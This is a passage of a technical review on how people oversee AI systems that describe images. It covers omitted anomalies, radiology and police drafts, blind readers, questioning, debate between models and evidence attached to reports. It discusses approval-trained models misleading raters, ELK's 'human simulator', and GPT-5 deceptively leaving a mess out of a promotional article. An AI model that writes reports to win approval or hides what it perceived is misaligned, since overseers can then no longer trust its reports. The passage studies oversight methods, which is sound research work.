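There is also a good argument that describers do the reverse, because people generally mention what is odd. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, found that speakers named an object's colour more often when the colour was unusual for that object. This habit is efficient. When guards are open in 2 per cent of frames, "guard open" conveys 5.6 bits of information and "guard closed" only 0.03, so a describer with room for one fact should report the open guard.

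A model can follow this habit only if it recognizes the anomaly. Given only the picture, none of Lai and Huang's six models answered more than 56 per cent of direct questions about strange scenes correctly, and a model that gets such a question wrong is unlikely to mention the oddity in a caption. Reports therefore plausibly lose faint or misread anomalies more often than ordinary details. The argument is weak for obvious anomalies that the model recognizes.

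### Signs that nobody has named

A description can also leave something out because there is no word for it, or because no expert knows that it matters. A well-known example comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs from more than 280,000 patients. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. Eye doctors knew of no sign that would let them do this, so even a doctor's most careful description would have left out whatever the network was using.

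People can find words for such signs later. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, studied a network of this kind, listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas, and tested them on new photographs. Five held up, including longer blood vessels with more branches in men. The researchers then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed at chance level before the training and did much better afterwards.

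The retinal case supports the argument less than it first appears to. A patient's sex is already in the medical record, so no decision depended on the missing sign. Poplin's network also predicted heart attacks and other major cardiac events, which do matter. It ranked patients by their risk of these events correctly about 70 per cent of the time, roughly as well as a standard risk calculator that uses ordinary facts such as blood pressure and smoking.

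The network could also still report its conclusion in one word, "female". But the reader doesn't get the reason, and so can't check the conclusion against the photograph. At the press, a model might detect a failing bearing from a pattern that no engineer has named, and write "bearing likely to fail". The supervisor would then have the decisive fact but would have to take it on trust. Researchers have shown that signs without names exist, but nobody has tested how often such a sign should settle a decision and the conclusion drawn from it also goes unreported.

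### Reports written to win approval

A model trained on people's ratings learns to write what they rate highly. Suppose the supervisor rates the model's description of each camera frame without looking at the frame. The reward then depends only on the wording, so one description, perhaps "Guard closed, worker clear of the press", earns the highest rating whatever the camera recorded. The model maximizes its reward by writing that description for every frame, and the supervisor then learns nothing about the frames from reading it.

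Checking some frames changes the incentive. Let a true but unwelcome line earn $h$. Let a falsely reassuring line earn 1 when nobody checks it and lose $P$ when somebody does. If the supervisor checks a share $c$ of the frames, false reassurance pays only while

$$(1-c) - cP > h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < \frac{1-h}{1+P}.$$

With $h = 0.5$ and $P = 4$, checking more than one frame in ten makes the honest line more rewarding, assuming a check always reveals the truth.

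Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a thief replacing the diamond with a fake, or with someone tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly unless its internal state reflected the tampering.

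The natural remedy is to ask. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would pass that training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
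- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same training score. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

When people can no longer tell what happened, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports a safe diamond. This would justify the strongest version of the argument, because the human simulator's answers follow the overseer's beliefs rather than the state of the vault. It therefore leaves out a fact precisely when the overseer could not have discovered it from the footage.

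The thought experiment also suggests that attaching footage to an AI's answer may not fix oversight through language. The people in it already watch the footage, but the theft doesn't appear there, so attaching more of it would not expose the theft. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system can find ways around them.

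They present this as a worst case that a good training method should handle, and write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. One proposal, which received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by the research group EleutherAI, notes that the most common way to study what a model knows is still to ask it in some form. A human simulator would pass that test even when the person asking was mistaken.

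Experiments with text give some support to the worry about approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems, although the models had become no better at the tasks. Those models are old, and none described images. It is plausible that approval training also makes a model leave unwelcome facts out of its visual reports, but these experiments did not test that.

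### What blind readers notice

The last premise is that an overseer can't tell from the report that anything is missing. Blind people who use image descriptions have the most experience of being in this position.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked six blind Twitter users to go through 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants about errors, and the captions contained phrases such as "I am not really confident".

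When a caption didn't fit the tweet, the participants usually found a way to reconcile the two. Hillary Clinton tweeted that some people "may say our best days are behind us", with a photograph of her walking on to a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman made sense of this by supposing that the skateboarder must be elderly. She had told the researchers that she normally asks her daughter about a photograph before sharing it, but she said she would probably have shared this one.

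MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of the warnings on 100 people with visual impairments. Each read ten tweets, with confidence phrased either as the chance that the caption was right or the chance that it was wrong. Four captions clashed with their tweets, and all four were at least partly false. Emphasizing the chance of error lowered these captions' average helpfulness rating from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The effect was in the right direction but small, and people told "There's a 90% chance I'm wrong" still tended to find the caption more helpful than not.

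Captions have improved greatly since then, but they are still hard to check. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 blind or low-vision people found only half of a recognition system's errors, even though they could vary the viewpoint and background of their pictures. They did no better on a second attempt. Some participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) blamed their own camera angle or lighting, rather than the model, when a description was wrong. They were more careful when the stakes were high, and one would not fully trust the AI about medicine.

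People catch errors most easily when they have another source. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) already knew the subject and so spotted a wrong measurement that the system had not flagged. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, low trust ratings typically followed an error that the user had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Trust was still fairly high, averaging 3.76 out of 5, even though the system gave false answers to more than a fifth of answerable questions.

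A second description can serve as another source. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind or low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult images and asked them to point out unreliable claims. Each person got one description for three of the images, a list of nine for another three, and a merged version of such a list for the rest, with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. The nine descriptions came from running three models three times each.

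| What people were given | Claims flagged per image | Flagged claims that were false | Flagged by mistake | Perceived reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 7 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 42 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged version and summary | 2.62 | 63 | 13 | 3.93 |

The remaining flags concerned speculation and opinion, except for a few irrelevant comments. Disagreement between descriptions evidently revealed many false statements that had gone unnoticed in a single fluent description, without greatly increasing mistaken suspicions.

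The same experiment complicates the premise about omissions, because people sometimes noticed them. With one description, people flagged 24 claims, 13 of them for lack of detail. One participant complained that the description of a medicine left out the dose. Another knew that an image was a graph and wondered why the description didn't mention the horizontal axis. They could tell that something was missing because they knew what medicine labels and graphs contain. A supervisor who knows that every line should report on the guard can likewise notice when one doesn't.

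Nobody has a similar reason to miss a tag, a leak or a stranger in the background. The summary helped here by listing details that only one model had mentioned. But if all nine descriptions omit the leak, comparing them won't reveal it. Researchers have shown that readers often can't detect a false statement from a single description. Readers can notice an omission if they know what to expect, but it is highly plausible that they often can't otherwise.

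### Radiologists editing a draft

Radiologists have the scan as well as the text, so they can catch an omission by comparing the two. *ReXErr* (2024) states that false findings and omissions in radiology reports often go unnoticed, but gives no figure for how often.

Results from clinical use are reassuring. Huang and colleagues studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported by editing AI drafts, and compared them with the same number from before the radiologists began using the drafts. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or in the frequency of omissions. The doctors evidently corrected a good deal, since the typical number of word changes on chest X-rays was 31 per cent of the draft's length.

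In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted one to three errors in half of the draft reports for 20 chest CT scans. Three readers made an average of 0.27 serious errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 with a standard template. The difference could be due to chance, and three readers are too few to rule out harm. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false. This would draw a reader's eye to an invented nodule but not to one the draft had omitted.

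*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a breast screening experiment in which ten experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms alone, and again six weeks later with an AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool missed 14 cancers. The readers caught a median of 71 per cent of these when working alone, but only 39 per cent when using the tool. They also moved their gaze to fewer places per second when using it.

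False marks did no comparable harm. On 14 mammograms of healthy patients that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the tool and 21 per cent without it. They could inspect a marked area and reject it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full study, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

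The researchers had deliberately filled the set with the tool's mistakes, so the size of the drop would not carry over to ordinary screening. The tool also marked images rather than writing reports. But the absence of a mark still seems to have reassured the readers, even though they had the whole image in front of them. An overseer can therefore fail to notice an omission even with access to more than the report.

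Wrong statements can also mislead radiologists who trust the source. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, again a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced.

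Radiologists' trust in AI drafts may also grow with use. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues had five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, with an AI draft for each X-ray. The share of drafts they accepted without changes rose from 54.6 to 60.2 per cent, and reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the researchers suggest that growing confidence explains the changes. Neither figure shows whether the radiologists had become better at using the drafts or had begun to check them less.

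### Police reports drafted from sound

Since 2024 the American company Axon, which makes body cameras, has sold Draft One, a program that writes a first draft of a police officer's report from the camera's audio but not its video. If a suspect puts down a knife and nobody mentions the knife, it won't be in the draft unless the officer adds it.

The officer was at the scene and can check the draft against memory. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges were not there, and many of them will read the report long before they watch the footage, if they watch it at all. Draft One marks gaps for the officer to fill in, which shows the officer some of the omissions. But it can mark a gap only where it detects that something is missing, and a silent action leaves no trace in the audio.

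The errors that have become public are false details that the software added. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept reports drafted with AI, and cited one that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. In Heber City, Utah, according to the television station Fox 13 (2025), a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up a film playing in the background. Any reader would catch the error about the frog, but the extra officer looks like an ordinary detail, so only someone who knew who had been at the scene could have caught it.

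No one has tested how often readers notice what such reports leave out. *No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, but the trial measured writing time, which the software did not reduce. Later studies may also lack the material they need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could compare what the program wrote with what the officer changed. California has since passed a law requiring police to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report.

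## Questioning and debate when the judge cannot see

An overseer who never sees the image can still question the model that described it, just as a lawyer who has only a police report can question the officer who signed it. The overseer can also put the same question to a second model or have two models argue. In each case the overseer remains a *blind judge*, someone who decides a question about an image from text alone.

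### Asking about the fault directly

The factory's model writes its lines without information about what the supervisor needs. Suppose the system instead prompts it with the question "Is there a fault?" for every frame. The model outputs "yes" for 95 per cent of frames with a fault and 5 per cent of frames without one. As before, 2 per cent of frames show a fault, a stop costs 1 and a missed fault costs 100.

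Out of 10,000 frames, 200 show a fault, and the model reports 190 of them. It also says yes for 490 of the 9,800 sound frames. Its answers are right in 190 + 9,310 = 9,500 frames, or 95 per cent, which is worse than the 98.2 per cent for the original line. But the supervisor now makes 680 stops and misses only 10 faults, so the expected cost per frame is

$$\frac{680 + 10 \times 100}{10{,}000} = 0.168.$$

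The cost was 1 with no report, 0.168 with the direct question, and 0.02 with the image. The direct question therefore recovers (1 − 0.168)/0.98, or about 85 per cent, of the image's value, compared with 18 per cent for the original line. It also carries about 51 per cent of what there was to know, compared with 37 per cent for the original line.

The 95 per cent is invented, and asking questions won't always produce that figure. The data-processing inequality limits an exchange of questions and answers just as it limits a single line. Questions can therefore correct errors in how the system reports what it saw, but they can correct errors in what it saw only if they make it look again, for example at a closer crop.

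### Descriptions written for a known question

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) compares descriptions written with and without knowledge of the question. The researchers had GPT-4o describe the pictures in 610 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, once from the picture alone and once with the question and answer options also provided. Eighteen language models then answered the questions from the text.

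Descriptions written with the question known raised accuracy by only about half a point on average, but they were half as long, which matters when a person has to read them. All eight models with ten billion parameters or fewer did better with these descriptions, by 0.7 to 3.0 points, while the other ten showed no consistent difference. Perhaps weaker readers are more easily confused by irrelevant detail. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because many of the questions don't depend on the picture. DeepSeek-V3 got 67 per cent right with no description and 74 per cent with either kind of description.

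A general description can lead a model to answer questions about details wrongly. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), models received their own captions along with the image. The captions helped with questions about the whole scene but turned a substantial share of right answers about small details into wrong ones. Neutral filler of the same length caused fewer errors, so the content of the captions contributed to the problem. At the factory, it would be safer to give the model the frame without the earlier line when asking about the guard.

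*BodyCam-VQA* (2026) describes a system that captions police body-camera video before anyone has a question about it. A vision-language model first summarizes a segment, then goes through the video again to answer probe questions about particular objects and interactions. A language model merges the summary and the answers into one caption. Such a system could recover a silent action that a draft made from audio would miss, if one of the questions covers it.

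### Text-only models that question a seeing one

Researchers have also built systems in which one model processes the image and a text-only model does most of the reasoning. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a small vision-language model, the perceiver, with a larger reasoner that could ask it for details over up to five turns. One of the reasoners was GPT-4o with its vision switched off, which allows a direct comparison with GPT-4o when it is given the image.

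| How the question was answered | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver alone (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 54.0% | 39.8% | 65.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without the image | 48.9% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o questioning the perceiver | 64.6% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o with the image | 68.3% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 36.4% |

MMMU and its harder successor MMMU-Pro contain college-level questions, while MathVista and MathVision contain visual mathematics. The conversation recovered about half of what GPT-4o gained from seeing the image on MathVision, about three quarters or more on the two MMMU sets, and all of it on MathVista. The score of DeepSeek-R1, which has no vision, rose from 36.8 to 57.2 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

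Most of that came from the first description. When Huang and colleagues allowed GPT-4o's perceiver only one reply, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The perceiver already had the question, so its first message could include most of what it could convey. The perceiver also gave the final answer after the discussion, so these results are more favourable than they would be for a supervisor who has to decide from the transcript.

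Further rounds helped more in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*. Their system has a 3-billion-parameter model that looks at the image and an 8-billion-parameter text model that can send it back for missing details. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 34.2 per cent with one round, 36.8 with two and 44.6 with three. (The paper assigns these figures to the "Vision" part of the benchmark, but its main results give 44.6 for the standard part and 33.3 for "Vision".)

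The seeing model in this system can crop the image and run text recognition, so another round of questioning may produce new evidence as well as more description. In one example, the question is about an animal on a poster, but the first description mentions only a church building. The system then divides the picture into a grid, enlarges the part with the poster and finds a person holding a dove, so the question helped correct an error in perception.

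The need for follow-up questions also depends on how the describer was trained. In *Clarification as Supervision*, Gkountouras and Titov (2025) trained two versions of a small captioner for a text-only reasoner, each with a different reward. One version received a reward of 1 whenever the reasoner answered correctly. The other received 1 if the reasoner answered correctly from the caption alone, but only 0.7 if the reasoner needed a clarification to do so.

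With the first captioner, allowing clarifications raised accuracy by 2.9 points on MathVision and 4.1 on MathVerse, another set of mathematical problems. With the second, which had learned to anticipate the requests, clarifications raised accuracy by 1.0 point on MathVision but lowered it by 2.5 on MathVerse. When the reasoner couldn't ask anything, the second captioner averaged 43.4 per cent across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for the first.

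Asking for clarification often didn't lead to a correct answer. The reasoner asked the first captioner for clarification on 41 per cent of MathVision problems, and without it answered only 22.9 per cent of those correctly. If the whole 2.9-point gain came from these problems, clarification raised accuracy on them to about 30 per cent. The reasoner evidently tended to ask about problems it would otherwise get wrong, but either the captioner's answers lacked the information it needed or the mathematics was too hard anyway.

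### Comparing independent describers

An overseer can find some errors by checking whether the parts of a report agree. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, asked models to list every shape in a crowded picture and state how many there were of each kind. For one picture of 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly, then stated counts that added up to 188. It produced a perfect list for 20 of 50 pictures, but its stated counts were wrong for 19 of those 20. An overseer who wants a count would do better to ask for a list and count the entries. Counting the entries didn't help significantly on photographs, where the list itself may miss objects.

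Comparing the report with a second one helps more, but a second report from the same model adds little. On tasks such as finding the right button on a screen, Shi and colleagues found that calling GPT-6.1 again exposed 17 per cent of its misses, while calling a cheaper model from a different maker exposed 61 per cent. The different model also raised more false alarms.

Suppose the factory asks two models its direct question, each with the 95 and 5 per cent rates above, and stops the press if either says yes. If their errors are independent, both models will miss only 0.25 per cent of faults, and the cost per frame falls from 0.168 to 0.12 despite almost twice as many false alarms. If they always make the same errors, the cost stays at 0.168.

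Real models fall between these two cases, and closer to the bad one than their number suggests. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared the answers of 17 vision-language models from eight families on 20,001 questions about photographs. The 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters, by a measure of how many separate patterns their errors followed. On 2.5 per cent of the questions, the best single model was right but the weighted vote of all 17 went against it. On another 1.1 per cent, no model was right, though the official answers to some of those questions may be wrong.

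Models from the same family had the most similar errors, so a factory should choose describers from different developers. Even separately trained models can make the same mistake, though. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three such models confidently gave the same wrong answer without using the relevant part of the picture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among language models in general, more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. So as describers improve, they will make fewer errors, but a second describer may catch a smaller share of them.

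The describers should also finish before they see each other's work, just as the witness in the earlier experiment wrote its account before anyone mentioned the accompanying text. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three language-model agents either discussed a question or reflected on it separately for the same number of rounds. The groups that discussed it agreed unanimously on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often, and those answers look the safest to an overseer because all three agents gave them.

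### One model arguing alone, or two against each other

Comparing two reports can show that they conflict, but not which one is right. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to settle that. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles most current uses of AI, in which a person asks one model a question and decides whether to believe the answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors that human judges made in an earlier consultancy experiment happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

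Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested both protocols with a judge that couldn't see. The debaters were four open vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each: two versions of Molmo (O and D), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MMMU, MathVista and MME, the last of which is a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures.

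For every pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions on which the two gave different answers. Each debater described the image, then argued for its own answer over two rounds. It could see the image throughout and, in the second round, its opponent's first argument. The judge received the question, both answers, both descriptions and the transcript. The researchers told it to list each debater's premises, score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, discard any premise without full marks, check the rest against that debater's own description, and then decide. In consultancy, one model argued for its answer on the same questions, for the same number of rounds, while the judge asked probing questions.

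| Model | Its own accuracy on the disagreements | After consultancy (gain in points) | After debate (gain in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% (+15.8) | 59.3% (+28.6) |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% (+14.0) | 58.7% (+21.0) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% (+10.1) | 58.6% (+13.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% (+4.9) | 60.5% (+5.5) |

All the consultants except Qwen2.5-VL also persuaded the judge more often than they were right. In debate, a model's share of wins roughly matched its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on the judge's explanations. Explanations from debates raised its average accuracy on benchmarks not used in the training from 45.3 to 52.1 per cent, while explanations from consultancy lowered it to 43.4 per cent.

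### Why the strongest debater gained least

Debate added 28.6 points for Molmo-O and 5.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge was right about 60 per cent of the time with either model, so the gain depends mostly on where the model started. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and in Molmo-O's disagreements it was usually the opponent. Each time the judge sided with a correct opponent, the result counts in the table as an improvement on Molmo-O's own answer. Qwen2.5-VL was already right in 55 per cent of its disagreements, so the judge had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones that it could overturn.

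The bottom row is the relevant comparison for a factory choosing a system, because the factory could always use the strongest model and skip the debate. By that measure, debate adds 5.5 points on the questions where models disagree and nothing on the rest. Its lead over consultancy is 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. When the consultant is usually right, an opponent has little to correct. With very unequal pairs, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME, both protocols made the answers worse, presumably because the judge sometimes overruled the better model.

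Some of the gain may also come from the judge's own reasoning. The judge was a much larger model than the debaters and was trained for reasoning, so it could work out some answers from the descriptions alone. That would explain why even consultancy with a weak model helped. The main results don't include a judge that read the two descriptions without the arguments, so they can't show how much the debate itself contributed.

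### Errors that never reach the judge

When both models give the same wrong answer, there is no debate. The published figures allow an estimate of how often this happened on the yes-or-no questions. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, then

$$\text{share on which both are wrong} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2},$$

because adding the two error rates counts every shared error twice and every disagreement once. The four models were wrong on 25 per cent of MME questions on average. There were 4,058 debates on MME across the six possible pairs, or about 28 per cent of its 2,374 questions for each pair. The formula gives (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.28)/2, or roughly 11 per cent. More than two fifths of a typical model's errors were therefore ones that its opponent shared, and even a perfect judge of the debates would have left all of them in place.

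The debaters also argued only for answers they had given themselves. This is a sensible way to get better answers from cooperative models, and it avoids a weakness of older experiments, which made consultancy look worse by assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time. But it provides little evidence about models that have learned to mislead, since such a model might agree with its opponent whenever a debate would expose it.

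### What a blind judge can check

Debate research on text suggests that arguments help when the judge checks them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second model criticized it. On a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, adding the critic gained 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and where the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony and summarize it. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

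Their judges could see the problem and the proposed solution, and could work through a counterexample themselves. A judge who can't see the image can't check a statement like "the guard is raised" in this way. The judge can still check arithmetic, logic and whether a debater contradicts itself, but must take the debaters' word for every premise about the picture. Debate should therefore work better for disputes about reasoning than about what the image shows.

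This means an eloquent false description could persuade the judge. Suppose one model writes that the guard is closed, its latch is down and a strip of yellow paint is visible along the lower edge, all of it invented. The other writes, correctly, that the guard looks open. Adhikari and Lapata instruct the judge to give a premise more credibility when it contains more detail, and the invented details agree with each other and with the model's own description, so the false account could easily win. They acknowledge the danger and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image, which would make the protocol more like debates in which the debaters reveal parts of the picture.

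Human judges may get more from debate than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which is why the debate group began below 50 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could also be due to chance.

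These debates had no images, and readers could use what they already knew to judge which side was more plausible. The factory supervisor can do the same with a claim about how presses work, but has no prior knowledge of this particular frame. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent when choosing between two answers is also a poor basis for running a press. If two describers disagree about the guard, the supervisor would do better to stop the machine than to read two rounds of argument.

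### What every report leaves out

Cross-examination works by exposing contradictions, but models that omit the same thing don't contradict each other. Shi and colleagues show formally that outputs alone are not generally enough to certify which report is more accurate, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs.

Suppose oil is leaking behind the press in one frame out of 200, and neither of the factory's two models ever mentions it. They give the same descriptions and the same arguments about the guard whether or not there is a leak. If $L$ stands for whether there is one, the whole transcript $T$ satisfies

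$$I(L;T) = 0.$$

The chance of a leak is still 0.5 per cent at the end of the debate, no matter how long it lasts or how carefully the supervisor reads it. If one of the models has represented the oil, a direct question about leaks might reveal that, but nothing in the transcript would give the supervisor a reason to ask.

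## Attaching parts of the evidence to the report

A single look at the floor behind the press would show the supervisor the oil leak that neither of the factory's two models mentioned. The supervisor doesn't have time to look at every frame, but software can attach a crop, a marked region or a few seconds of video to a report, and the supervisor can open some frames in full. What the supervisor learns this way depends largely on who chose the footage.

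### A judge who sees six pixels

The smallest part of an image that can be attached to a report is one pixel. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes an experiment with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a picture hidden from the judge. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a single pixel until the judge had four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better.

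The judge was a network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few random pixels. The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge during these simulations, which brought them close to perfect play. The liar could try all nine false digits for each picture, and the honest debater had to beat every one.

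| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column makes debate look more helpful than it is, because there the judge only has to choose between two digits. The judge chooses among ten both with random pixels and in debates where the liar can change its claim, and those debates still show gains of 11.5 and 15 points over random pixels. Commitment helps because an uncommitted liar can wait and pick any false digit that the revealed pixels don't rule out. An overseer can apply the same rule by having a model record its answer before it selects evidence for that answer.

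A revealed pixel differs from a claim because software copies it straight from the picture. The liar chooses which pixel to show but can't change its value. Irving and colleagues compare this with a coin toss: nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. In the earlier notation, a report $R$ can't carry more about a fault $F$ than the model's representation holds. If software attaches a crop $C$ from the frame,

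$$I(F;R,C) = I(F;R) + I(F;C \mid R),$$

and the frame sets the limit on the last term, whatever the model's representation has lost. A crop can show the supervisor a crack that the model never detected.

Selected evidence can still mislead, as the liar's wins show. Most of them involved the digits 8 and 9, with a 5 passing for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, but to refute an 8, the honest debater needed to show blank paper where an 8 would have a stroke. Similarly, a small crop from an image of the press can prove that the guard is open, but it can't prove that there is no oil leak anywhere.

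Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people, in which two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could talk freely and draw rectangles, but could reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest player says a spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar must either accept this or dispute it at a particular pixel, which the honest player can then reveal. The honest player usually won, although the researchers left a formal test for later. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up that used debate to train an image classifier.

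Letting a judge check one small part of a picture can settle a dispute about the whole picture. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that also works for objects in a picture. Suppose one model counts 173 rivets and another counts 188. Each gives separate counts for the left and right halves, and their counts must differ for at least one half. They split that half again, and after about eight splits the dispute concerns a crop containing roughly one rivet. The judge looks only at that crop. The method depends on an opponent who has seen the picture and will object to a false count, so it doesn't catch rivets that both models miss.

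### Debaters who can point

In *Debate with Images*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fang, Hou and colleagues at Peking University let debaters mark and enlarge parts of a picture. They study deception, which they define as a response that misrepresents the model's own reading of the image, as shown in its written reasoning. Mistaking a deer for a horse is only an error under this definition, but the response is deceptive if the model's reasoning identifies a deer and it then tells a hopeful owner that the animal is a horse.

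In one of the 1,013 cases written for the study, a school wants an article to promote its music festival and supplies a photograph of the venue in a mess after a concert. GPT-5 noted the mess in its reasoning, planned to emphasize the excitement instead, and wrote about stage lights and a starlit lawn. This is an error of saying, because the model recognized the mess but left it out.

The annotators revised each case until deception appeared in tests on ten models, sometimes by adding a threat of shutdown, so the cases can't show how often models deceive in ordinary use. The definition of deception also requires the answer to contradict the model's written reasoning, so it doesn't cover cases where a model perceives the mess but never writes it down.

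Judges in the detection test received 582 responses along with the reasoning behind them. In a debate, one model argued that a response was deceptive and another argued that it wasn't.

| Judge | Judging alone | Text-only debate | Debate with marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
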